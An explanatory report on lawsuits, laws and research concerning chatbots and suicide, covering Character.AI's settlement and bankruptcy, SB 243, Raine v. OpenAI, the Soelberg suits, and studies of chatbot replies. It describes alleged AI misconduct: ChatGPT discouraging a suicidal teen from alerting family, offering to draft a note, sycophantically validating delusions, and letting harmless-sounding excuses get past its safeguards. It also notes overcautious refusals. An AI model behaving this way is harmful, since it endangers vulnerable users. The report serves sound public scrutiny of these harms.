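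Garcia's lawyers had already sued in Texas in December 2024 over harm to two other minors. Three more suits followed in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. In the summer of 2025, a family in California sued OpenAI over their son's conversations with ChatGPT.

Some complaints may never have reached a public court. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), another mother said that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration, a private alternative to a lawsuit. The company cited a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. Arbitration usually produces no public ruling, so a company that can impose it on young users keeps those users' cases out of the public record.

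On 29 October 2025, 20 months after Sewell's death, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce age checks. Teenagers could still use the app for other things, such as making videos and stories. This went much further than the help message Chai added in 2023, because it removed open-ended chat for minors altogether.

The change shows that the company could run its app without offering open-ended chat to minors. It does not prove that the earlier app was defective, and American evidence rules generally bar plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove that. Lawmakers and regulators were also pressing the company at the time, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason for the change.

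### What the settlement leaves unproved

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not disclose the terms. The deadline for gathering evidence in Garcia's case was still four months away.

As a result, no court decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, or whether Garcia's component theory against Google could withstand Shazeer's sworn denial. No appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot's output is speech. A company may settle because it expects to lose, wants to avoid legal costs, or wants to keep internal documents out of a public trial. An outsider cannot tell from the payment, whatever it was, which of these reasons mattered most.

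A settlement with families does not stop a state from suing. The Kentucky Attorney General filed a complaint alleging that the chatbots exposed children to sexual conversations and trivialised self-harm. The company called child safety a "top priority".

### Bankruptcy and a sale of the chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, as it confirmed in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The lawsuits may have contributed, but the company's founders had also left for Google, and it no longer offered open-ended chats to teenagers.

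In early December the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the buyer for the app, the brand and the AI models. The company valued the bid at over $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid a further $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Together the bids equal about a twentieth of the $1 billion at which investors had valued the company in 2023.

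The conversations are now also an asset for sale. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. They say the data include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The company tried to keep the buyer's backer secret, but the judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that a draft contract from November omitted all nine conditions that states had set for handling user data.

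The company has since said that it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18. It can keep that promise only if it knows which users are under 18, and for most of its history it did little to check. A hearing on 7 and 8 December is due to decide whether the sales go through, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

Bankruptcy also makes lawsuits a weaker remedy. It puts most private suits against the company on hold, and families with unpaid claims generally have to share what is left with other creditors. Buyers of a bankrupt company's assets usually take them free of most old claims, so the app can keep running after the company that families sued is gone.

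### California's SB 243 and the federal inquiry

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and it exempts customer-service bots and some video-game characters. As signed, it places these duties on the companies that offer them:

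| Who is protected | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| All users | Say that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled |
| All users | Maintain and publish a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services |
| All users | Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors |
| Users it knows are minors | Say that they are talking to AI, and by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break |
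| Users it knows are minors | Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct |

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages of $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. Because the statute sets out the duties, a family has less need to argue about whether an app is a product, but they still have to show that the violation injured them.

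The law's crisis protocol is probably its most valuable part, because it would have applied when Sewell wrote openly about suicide, months before the chatbot's ambiguous reply, "please do". The other protections are weaker. The duties towards minors apply only if the company knows a user's age, which the law does not require it to check. The rule on sexual content targets images and direct encouragement, so it may not cover much of the written role-play that Garcia describes. Reminders that a character is not human may also do little for a user who is already attached to it, if the LaMDA paper was right that people respond socially to such systems even when they know they are talking to a machine.

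On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He objected that the bill could amount to a total ban for minors. Two weeks later, Character.AI announced that it would ban minors from open-ended chat.

New York's law on AI companions took effect slightly earlier, on 5 November 2025. It also requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. But users cannot sue under the law, which the state's attorney general enforces.

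The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry on 11 September 2025. It ordered Character Technologies, Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. The FTC can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so receiving one is not evidence of wrongdoing. These studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

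SB 243 will also take time to produce evidence. The law took effect in January 2026, but its annual reporting requirement does not begin until July 2027. Companies must then report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services.

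## Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after seven months of regular conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Unlike Sewell Setzer, who had used a companion app made for role-play, Adam used a general-purpose chatbot, at first for homework.

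The parents' account comes from the *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, and no court has yet found it to be true. The complaint quotes many of Adam's chats. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context".

### From homework to confidant

In September 2024 Adam asked ChatGPT about geometry and chemistry, and in October he used it to study California's driving laws. Later that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and could feel nothing about the recent deaths of his dog and his grandmother. In December he wrote that it calmed him to know he could take his own life if something went terribly wrong. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone and that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch".

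The Raines allege that from January ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, sometimes with details of crisis services. They also allege that he attempted suicide four times between 22 March and 4 April and told the chatbot each time. After the second attempt, he wrote that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT answered, "You're not invisible to me." A few days later, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

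On 10 April Adam told ChatGPT that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong, and it offered to help him write them a letter. Hours before his death he sent it a photograph of his preparations, and it replied with technical comments. The complaint dates the offer of the letter inconsistently, placing it both on 10 April and five days before he died.

Even the excerpts his parents' lawyers chose include some helpful replies. In March ChatGPT told Adam that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to", and it suggested medical attention after two of the attempts. Some of its worst replies contain no information about methods, and a filter for dangerous instructions would probably allow a message inviting a boy to confide only in the chatbot.

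### What the filters flagged

The two sides have published these figures about Adam's chats:

| Figure | Who gives it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 377 messages flagged for self-harm, 181 with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90% | The Raines | Alleged |
| A rise from 2–3 flagged messages a week in December to over 20 a week in April | The Raines | Alleged |
| 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT | The Raines | Alleged |
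| An average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March | The Raines | Alleged |
| A self-harm score of 0% for his last photograph | The Raines | Alleged |
| No conversation ever stopped by OpenAI's systems | The Raines | Alleged |
| More than 100 replies directing him to seek help | OpenAI | Claimed in its defence |

None of these is an admission. OpenAI's figure supports its own case, so it needs as much checking as the family's.

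The Raines' lawyers say OpenAI recorded the flags in real time. They attribute the score for the photograph to OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that outside programmers can also use, so the lawyers could have produced such scores from Adam's chat history after his death. If they did, the scores show what the classifier can detect, but not that an alert reached anyone at OpenAI.

The lawyers also cite OpenAI's claim that the tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, because if 1% of messages concern self-harm, a filter that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

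The Raines allege that by April Adam was having more than 300 chats a day. If that figure counts messages, the filters flagged about 1% of them. More than half of all the flags had a confidence of 50% or less, so most of them were weak evidence individually. The rise over four months was much stronger evidence, but only a person or a program reviewing weeks of chats together could have noticed it. The photograph's score of 0% points to the same weakness, because a classifier that examines a picture without the conversation may find nothing alarming in it.

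### Who would have read a flagged chat?

The Raines allege that OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations and send messages to human reviewers, but chose not to do so for suicide and self-harm. They point out that ChatGPT does refuse requests for song lyrics and other copyrighted text.

OpenAI's account of its procedures partly supports the plaintiffs. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI published on the day the Raines sued, says that the company sends the conversations of users who plan to harm others to a small team of trained reviewers. The team can ban accounts, and OpenAI may tell the police about an imminent threat. For users who might harm themselves, the post describes automatic blocking, referrals to helplines and reminders to take a break, but no human reviewers. The company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

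There is a reasonable case for not involving the police, since people may stop confiding in a chatbot, or lie to it, if they expect a police visit, and a false alarm can do real damage. But a trained reviewer could instead have offered Adam a conversation with a counsellor or contacted a parent.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025, arguing mainly that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company wrote that Adam had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, from several years before he used it. The Raines' complaint supports this account of his history, quoting a chat in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

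Raine's history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, but doesn't rule it out. In California, a cause generally has to be a substantial factor in the harm, not the only one. People who have had suicidal thoughts before may also be the most affected by a bad reply.

OpenAI also relies on the more than 100 replies that directed Adam to crisis services and people he trusted. The Raines accept that ChatGPT repeatedly gave him a hotline number. If both sides' counts are right, ChatGPT mentioned suicide roughly twelve times for each referral. That ratio is crude, since a referral may itself mention suicide. The reply after a referral matters more, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT often went on to answer the question.

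The company's third argument is that Adam misused ChatGPT. In *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, NBC News reported the terms that OpenAI says he broke. They require users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and they forbid users to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards or use it for suicide or self-harm. The terms also state that people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk".

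Adam seems to have used prompt manipulation, since the Raines themselves say he got past warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions. But they allege that ChatGPT had first suggested such a reason to him. OpenAI's description of the use as "unforeseeable" is also hard to accept. The company says it has trained its models since early 2023 to respond to people who want to hurt themselves, so it expected such users.

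OpenAI also blamed the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports the company's claim that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. This argument also works against OpenAI, because if his distress was obvious to people who saw him at home or at school, it was at least as obvious in months of messages about suicide.

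Its last main defence is Section 230, the US law that largely protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post. Courts have not settled whether it covers text that a company's own model generates.

OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal. In December 2025, it said the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed, so outsiders may eventually be able to check the excerpts against the rest.

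### Why guardrails weaken in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged outside court, in its August 2025 post, that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its safety rules after many messages. The admission concerns the product in general, not any particular reply to Adam.

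A likely reason is that the conversation gradually fills the context window. In a new conversation, a message about suicide stands out and resembles the examples the developer used to train the model to suggest help. After hundreds of messages, the window also contains the chatbot's earlier replies, written in the voice of a close friend, and the most likely continuation is another reply of that kind. Any earlier answer to a borderline question also becomes part of the pattern.

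Starting a new chat does not necessarily solve the problem. Adam used GPT-4o, which had a memory feature that carried details between conversations. The Raines allege that it had stored his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". OpenAI wrote in August that it was still researching how to make the model respond properly when someone mentions suicide in one chat and then opens another. The model could therefore keep a friendly tone in a new chat without reliably taking earlier warning signs into account.

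OpenAI's own tests suggest how large the effect may be. The Raines' lawyers cite the report that accompanied GPT-5 in August 2025, in which GPT-4o correctly handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions in a single-prompt test but 73.5% in a test with several rounds of conversation. The second test may also have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a perfect score on single prompts was little evidence of how GPT-4o would behave in a conversation like Adam's.

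Long use is risky even if the guardrails don't weaken. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply to one in every hundred messages about suicide, and these errors are independent, someone who sends a hundred such messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An error rate that looks low in a test can therefore make a harmful reply likely for the users most at risk.

### An instruction to stay in the conversation

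The Raines also blame changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and to the guidelines that preceded it. They allege that from 2022 OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI issued a new version of the guidelines, which instructed ChatGPT to give users a space "to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, they say, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

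The older rule was narrower than the Raines suggest. As they quote it, it covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which does not obviously include a user's statement that he feels suicidal. They also link the February change to a sharp rise in Adam's use of ChatGPT. His worsening state could explain that rise just as well, and rewriting a guideline does not by itself change a trained model.

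OpenAI had a reason for letting ChatGPT continue conversations about suicide. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that a member of the company's safety team told The New York Times that users who bring up the subject find it jarring when the chatbot cuts them off. Crisis counsellors also stay on the line with callers, but they can bring in a colleague or an ambulance, which ChatGPT could not do.

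The two sides also disagree about how GPT-4o was tested before its launch. The Raines allege that Altman moved up the launch to beat Google by a day and that OpenAI compressed months of safety tests into one week. Part of their evidence comes from OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, so that part is weak evidence about tests for users in distress. OpenAI's answer said the model had passed thorough mental health testing. The company's account of an update to GPT-4o, published six months before the answer, makes that claim less reassuring.

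### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the ChatGPT update it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The sycophancy arose in the second stage of training, where OpenAI combines several reward signals, which rate a model's replies for qualities such as correctness and safety. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

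The update then did generally well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results. It released the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI watched user feedback over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good.

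The April update to GPT-4o cannot explain Adam's death, because he died 13 days before OpenAI released it. The Raines' complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence about the product Adam used, but OpenAI was describing the April update.

The episode is still relevant to his case in two ways. OpenAI wrote that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so they knew of the tendency before the update made it worse. It also admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its pre-release checks. OpenAI did test answers about suicide, but its mental health testing was hardly "thorough", since it left out whether users were becoming dependent on the chatbot.

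The Raines go further and allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to create dependency. OpenAI denies that it aims to hold people's attention. The Decoder reports that a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. That gives the allegation some support but is far from proof that anyone tuned the model to keep distressed users talking. The evidence against Chai was more direct, because its staff published the scoring system they used to lengthen conversations.

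### Twelve cases before one judge

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Four were about people who had died, and in the other three the plaintiffs sued over harm to themselves. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for coordination, a California procedure in which one judge handles related cases from different counties. The cases remain separate, but the judge can decide shared questions once and prevent contradictory rulings.

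San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted a request on 3 February 2026 to coordinate twelve cases, including *Raine*, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a murdered woman, opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over, so the Raines, who had sued first, had to wait for the others.

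Progress since then has been slow. In August 2026, a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By then the litigation also named Microsoft as a defendant. Meanwhile, plaintiffs kept filing new suits. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported one in June, by a mother who alleges the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

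### The Soelberg suits

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Two lawsuits blame ChatGPT. First County Bank sued in state court on behalf of Adams's estate, and about three weeks later Emily Lyons sued in federal court on behalf of Soelberg's estate.

Lyons alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg he was not crazy, that he had computer chips implanted in his brain, and that enemies were trying to assassinate him. It also allegedly told him that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. Lyons acknowledges in her complaint that Soelberg had struggled with alcohol. The alleged failure is sycophancy towards a man with delusions. OpenAI has admitted something similar in general terms, writing in a post about changes to ChatGPT that in rare instances GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional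 dependency".

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because of the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that the two cases involve different questions, since a jury could find that ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg's suicide but not to his mother's death, or the reverse. His ruling allows both suits to continue at once but does not decide whether OpenAI was responsible.

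The lawsuit by Adams's estate is in one respect harder for OpenAI to defend against than the Raines' lawsuit. Adams is not alleged to have been the user in these conversations, so the company can't easily argue that she misused the product or accepted its risks. It can still argue that Soelberg's own decision caused her death.

Her case also shows a limit of the human review that OpenAI described in August 2025, which covers users who are planning to harm others. A man who believes that his mother is trying to kill him may write about her as a threat for weeks without ever mentioning a plan to harm her.

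### Nine states and a boy in Lebanon

State governments also began suing in 2026. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June in a state circuit court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls and disputing it with the words "Not so."

Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and the public by saying its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. They cite suicide, violence, delusions and bad medical advice as examples of harm.

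A deception claim depends largely on what OpenAI promised and what it knew. The states may therefore be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case. But the states coordinated their eight suits and share the same lawyers, and the complaints contain long identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent investigations.

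On the same day, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, sued in San Francisco over his son's suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led Mathias into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. It says he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

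If that is right, OpenAI cannot defend itself by pointing to earlier risk factors, as it did in Adam's case. The link between the chats and the death is harder to establish, though, because a discussion of philosophy is not harmful in itself. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, Charbel Habib says the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The transcripts could show who raised the subject and what ChatGPT wrote about it, which a word count can't.

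Tech Justice Law filed two other suits that week, for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Both allege that ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis, and both are now recovering. Tech Justice Law expects all three cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

As of early December 2026, no public ruling has decided the merits of any of these cases, so no judge or jury has found that ChatGPT was defective or caused any of the deaths. KQED reported on 1 December that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The most significant American ruling on such claims remains the one in *Garcia*, which allowed a suit against another company to continue. That suit later settled.

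### What OpenAI changed

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The controls arrived in September 2025 and include safety notifications to parents about a teenager's use of ChatGPT. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages to apply its protections for teenagers to people who had not given their real age. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month.

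In late February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify if the user might need support. Of the changes, this and the notifications to parents most directly address the gap in Adam's case, because they bring in a person who knows the user. But someone has to set them up beforehand, so ChatGPT may have nobody to notify if a teenager hides his use of it or an adult has no one he trusts.

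OpenAI also changed the model. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced the replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65–80%. In conversations about suicide, the share of replies that met those standards rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI reported that the new model was over 95% reliable in longer conversations. It used language models to grade some of the accompanying safety tests.

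In 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which give the model a short account of earlier context that matters for safety, to help it recognize warning signs that build up over time. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. They are a sensible response to the weakness in Adam's case, where single messages revealed much less than the overall pattern.

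These results come from OpenAI's own tests. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) described an outside test, but that test predates the changes and can serve only as a baseline. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour, but gave detailed plans for self-injury, drug use or severe dieting once they offered an innocent reason for asking. It also wrote suicide letters to family and friends with little prompting. Repeating the test on the current model would show whether a harmless-sounding excuse still gets past the warnings, as the Raines say it did for their son.

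## What the evidence shows about chatbots and self-harm

Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide raise three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is whether the chatbot wrote a harmful message, which a complete chat log can show. The second is whether the message contributed to a death, which has to be judged from the log and everything else known about the person. The third is whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides among all their users. Answering that requires comparing users with similar people who did not use a chatbot, so no single log is enough.

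Chatbots might prevent more suicides than they cause, but OpenAI could still be responsible for one of the deaths now before the California courts. Similarly, a medicine that saves far more patients than it harms may still have killed a particular patient.

### How many users write about suicide

Companies rarely publish how many of their users are in distress, but OpenAI did so on 27 October 2025. It estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. The groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

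ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, as Platformer noted. Of 800 million, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week, and 0.07% is 560,000. By February 2026 OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users, so the two numbers would be 1.35 million and 630,000 if the percentages had not changed. OpenAI did not update the percentages in that post or in its May post on long conversations. It has since released its first report on teenagers' use, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

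To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and searched live traffic for matches. The company warns that the results "may change materially" as its methods improve. One reason is that when the thing being counted is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the count. If 15 in 10,000 users are planning suicide, a detector that catches 14 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 114 people, of whom about 100 are false alarms. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, there will be about ten false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, but its post gives no error rates, so outsiders can't correct the figure. The 0.15% also leaves out people who only hint at what they are thinking.

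Even a perfect count would measure distress among users, not harm done by ChatGPT, because it would include people who were suicidal before they opened the app and people whom the conversation helped.

### The deaths to expect without any chatbot

More than 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, according to Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*. In a world of about eight billion people, that is roughly 9 per 100,000. A group of 800 million people with the same rate would have this many deaths a year:

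*800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000*

That is nearly 1,400 a week. The true figure could be quite different, since ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population. The United States had about 49,000 suicides in 2023, or roughly 15 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 120,000 of the same 800 million people would die by suicide each year. At either rate, tens of thousands of ChatGPT users would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

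Some ChatGPT users who die by suicide will have written to it about how they felt. If only one in ten did, about 7,200 families a year could find a distressing chat log. We would therefore expect such logs, or a dozen lawsuits based on them, whether ChatGPT is harmful, harmless or mildly protective. A 5% change in its users' suicide rate, in either direction, would change the number of deaths by 3,600 a year. The news might look much the same whether deaths rose or fell, because prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits.

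The same arithmetic limits what a company can do with a flagged chat. Even if all of a week's 1,400 deaths were among the 1.2 million users who showed signs of planning, only about one in 870 of those users would die that week. Trained staff also find it hard to predict suicide. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. The better argument for responding carefully to every suicidal message is that a careful reply has little downside, even when the user would not have died by suicide.

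### What one transcript can add

Jurors can sometimes work out what happened to one person from a transcript, which they can't do from a base rate. The transcript has to contain things that would be hard to explain if the chatbot had played no part. Hours of sad conversation are weak evidence, because a desperate person would probably produce them anyway. The evidence is much stronger if a user writes that he is about to tell his mother, the chatbot advises against it, and he then tells nobody. For the same reason, a change of plan minutes after a reply is stronger evidence than one a month later.

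It is hardest to establish what would have happened without the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend. Her chat log may be the only record of those thoughts, but it can't show whether she would have told one of those people if she hadn't had the chatbot.

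### Thirty questions, asked again and again

Researchers can at least measure how often chatbots give bad replies. In the best-known test, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, wrote 30 questions about suicide, ranging from requests for statistics to requests for help with an attempt. Thirteen clinicians rated how dangerous a direct answer to each would be. In October 2024, the team asked models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times each and collected 9,000 replies, 404 Media reported.

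All three chatbots refused the most dangerous questions every time but had trouble with those in the middle of the risk scale. ChatGPT answered 78% of high-risk questions directly but only 73% of low-risk ones, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). Gemini was too cautious and would not name the US state with the highest suicide rate. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, describes the same pattern across four studies, with reasonable judgments at the extremes and poor ones in between.

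The RAND team had reached the models through an application programming interface (API), which programmers use to build a model into their own products. Ordinary users go through an app, where the company can add a system prompt and filters. The follow-up, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compared the two routes in March 2026, with the same questions, five newer models and 30,000 replies.

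| Risk of a direct answer | Answered directly through the API | Answered directly in the app |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Very high | 24.8% | 4.6% |
| All questions | 77.4% | 62.2% |

For one of the most dangerous questions, Claude gave a direct answer 100 times out of 100 through the API and never in its app. Gemini was the exception overall, answering slightly more often in its app than through the API. The apps' extra safeguards prevent many direct answers, but a small company that builds a homework helper or a video-game character on the API may be operating without those safeguards.

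The API results are also worse than in 2024, when all three models refused every question in the top category. The companies had replaced those models by 2026, so the comparison is rough, but it does not support the idea that newer models are automatically more careful.

Both studies use a crude measure, because a direct answer can be the right one when someone asks what to do about suicidal thoughts, and a flat refusal can leave a desperate person without help. About two thirds of the direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions also referred the user to help.

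### How a therapist would have replied

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*. A psychiatrist on the team helped write ten messages, two for each of five symptoms, such as delusions and suicidal thoughts. Each message came with a clear test of whether a reply was safe. In one, a user who has just lost his job asks for a fact he could use in a suicide attempt, and the safe reply withholds it.

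GPT-4o and the Llama models replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time on average, even with a system prompt built from clinical guidelines. Sixteen human therapists did so 7% of the time. The models performed worst on delusions. When a user wrote that he knew he was dead, none of them told him he was alive. Five chatbots sold or offered to the public for therapy replied appropriately to only about half the messages, though ten messages are too few to rank them.

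In a separate experiment, the team gave models short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence and asked, for example, whether they would be willing to work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. A model that gives such answers in a survey might still respond kindly to a user with schizophrenia, so the unsafe replies are more worrying. All these figures are for products from early 2025.

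### Current models in longer conversations

OpenAI admitted in 2025 that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, which tests using single messages don't capture. Two studies from late 2026 test longer exchanges with recent models.

Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers in London. They scripted an everyday conversation of 21 turns (one message and one reply each) in which a user wants help with texting a friend or cooking with pasta and an egg. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as bad sleep and a poor appetite. None of the signs is an emergency by itself. In some runs all five appeared in the last message, and in others they were spread across the conversation. Two of the support workers judged how strongly a good assistant should respond to each version, and they expected nearly the same response to both.

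| Model | Met the standard, signs in one message | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

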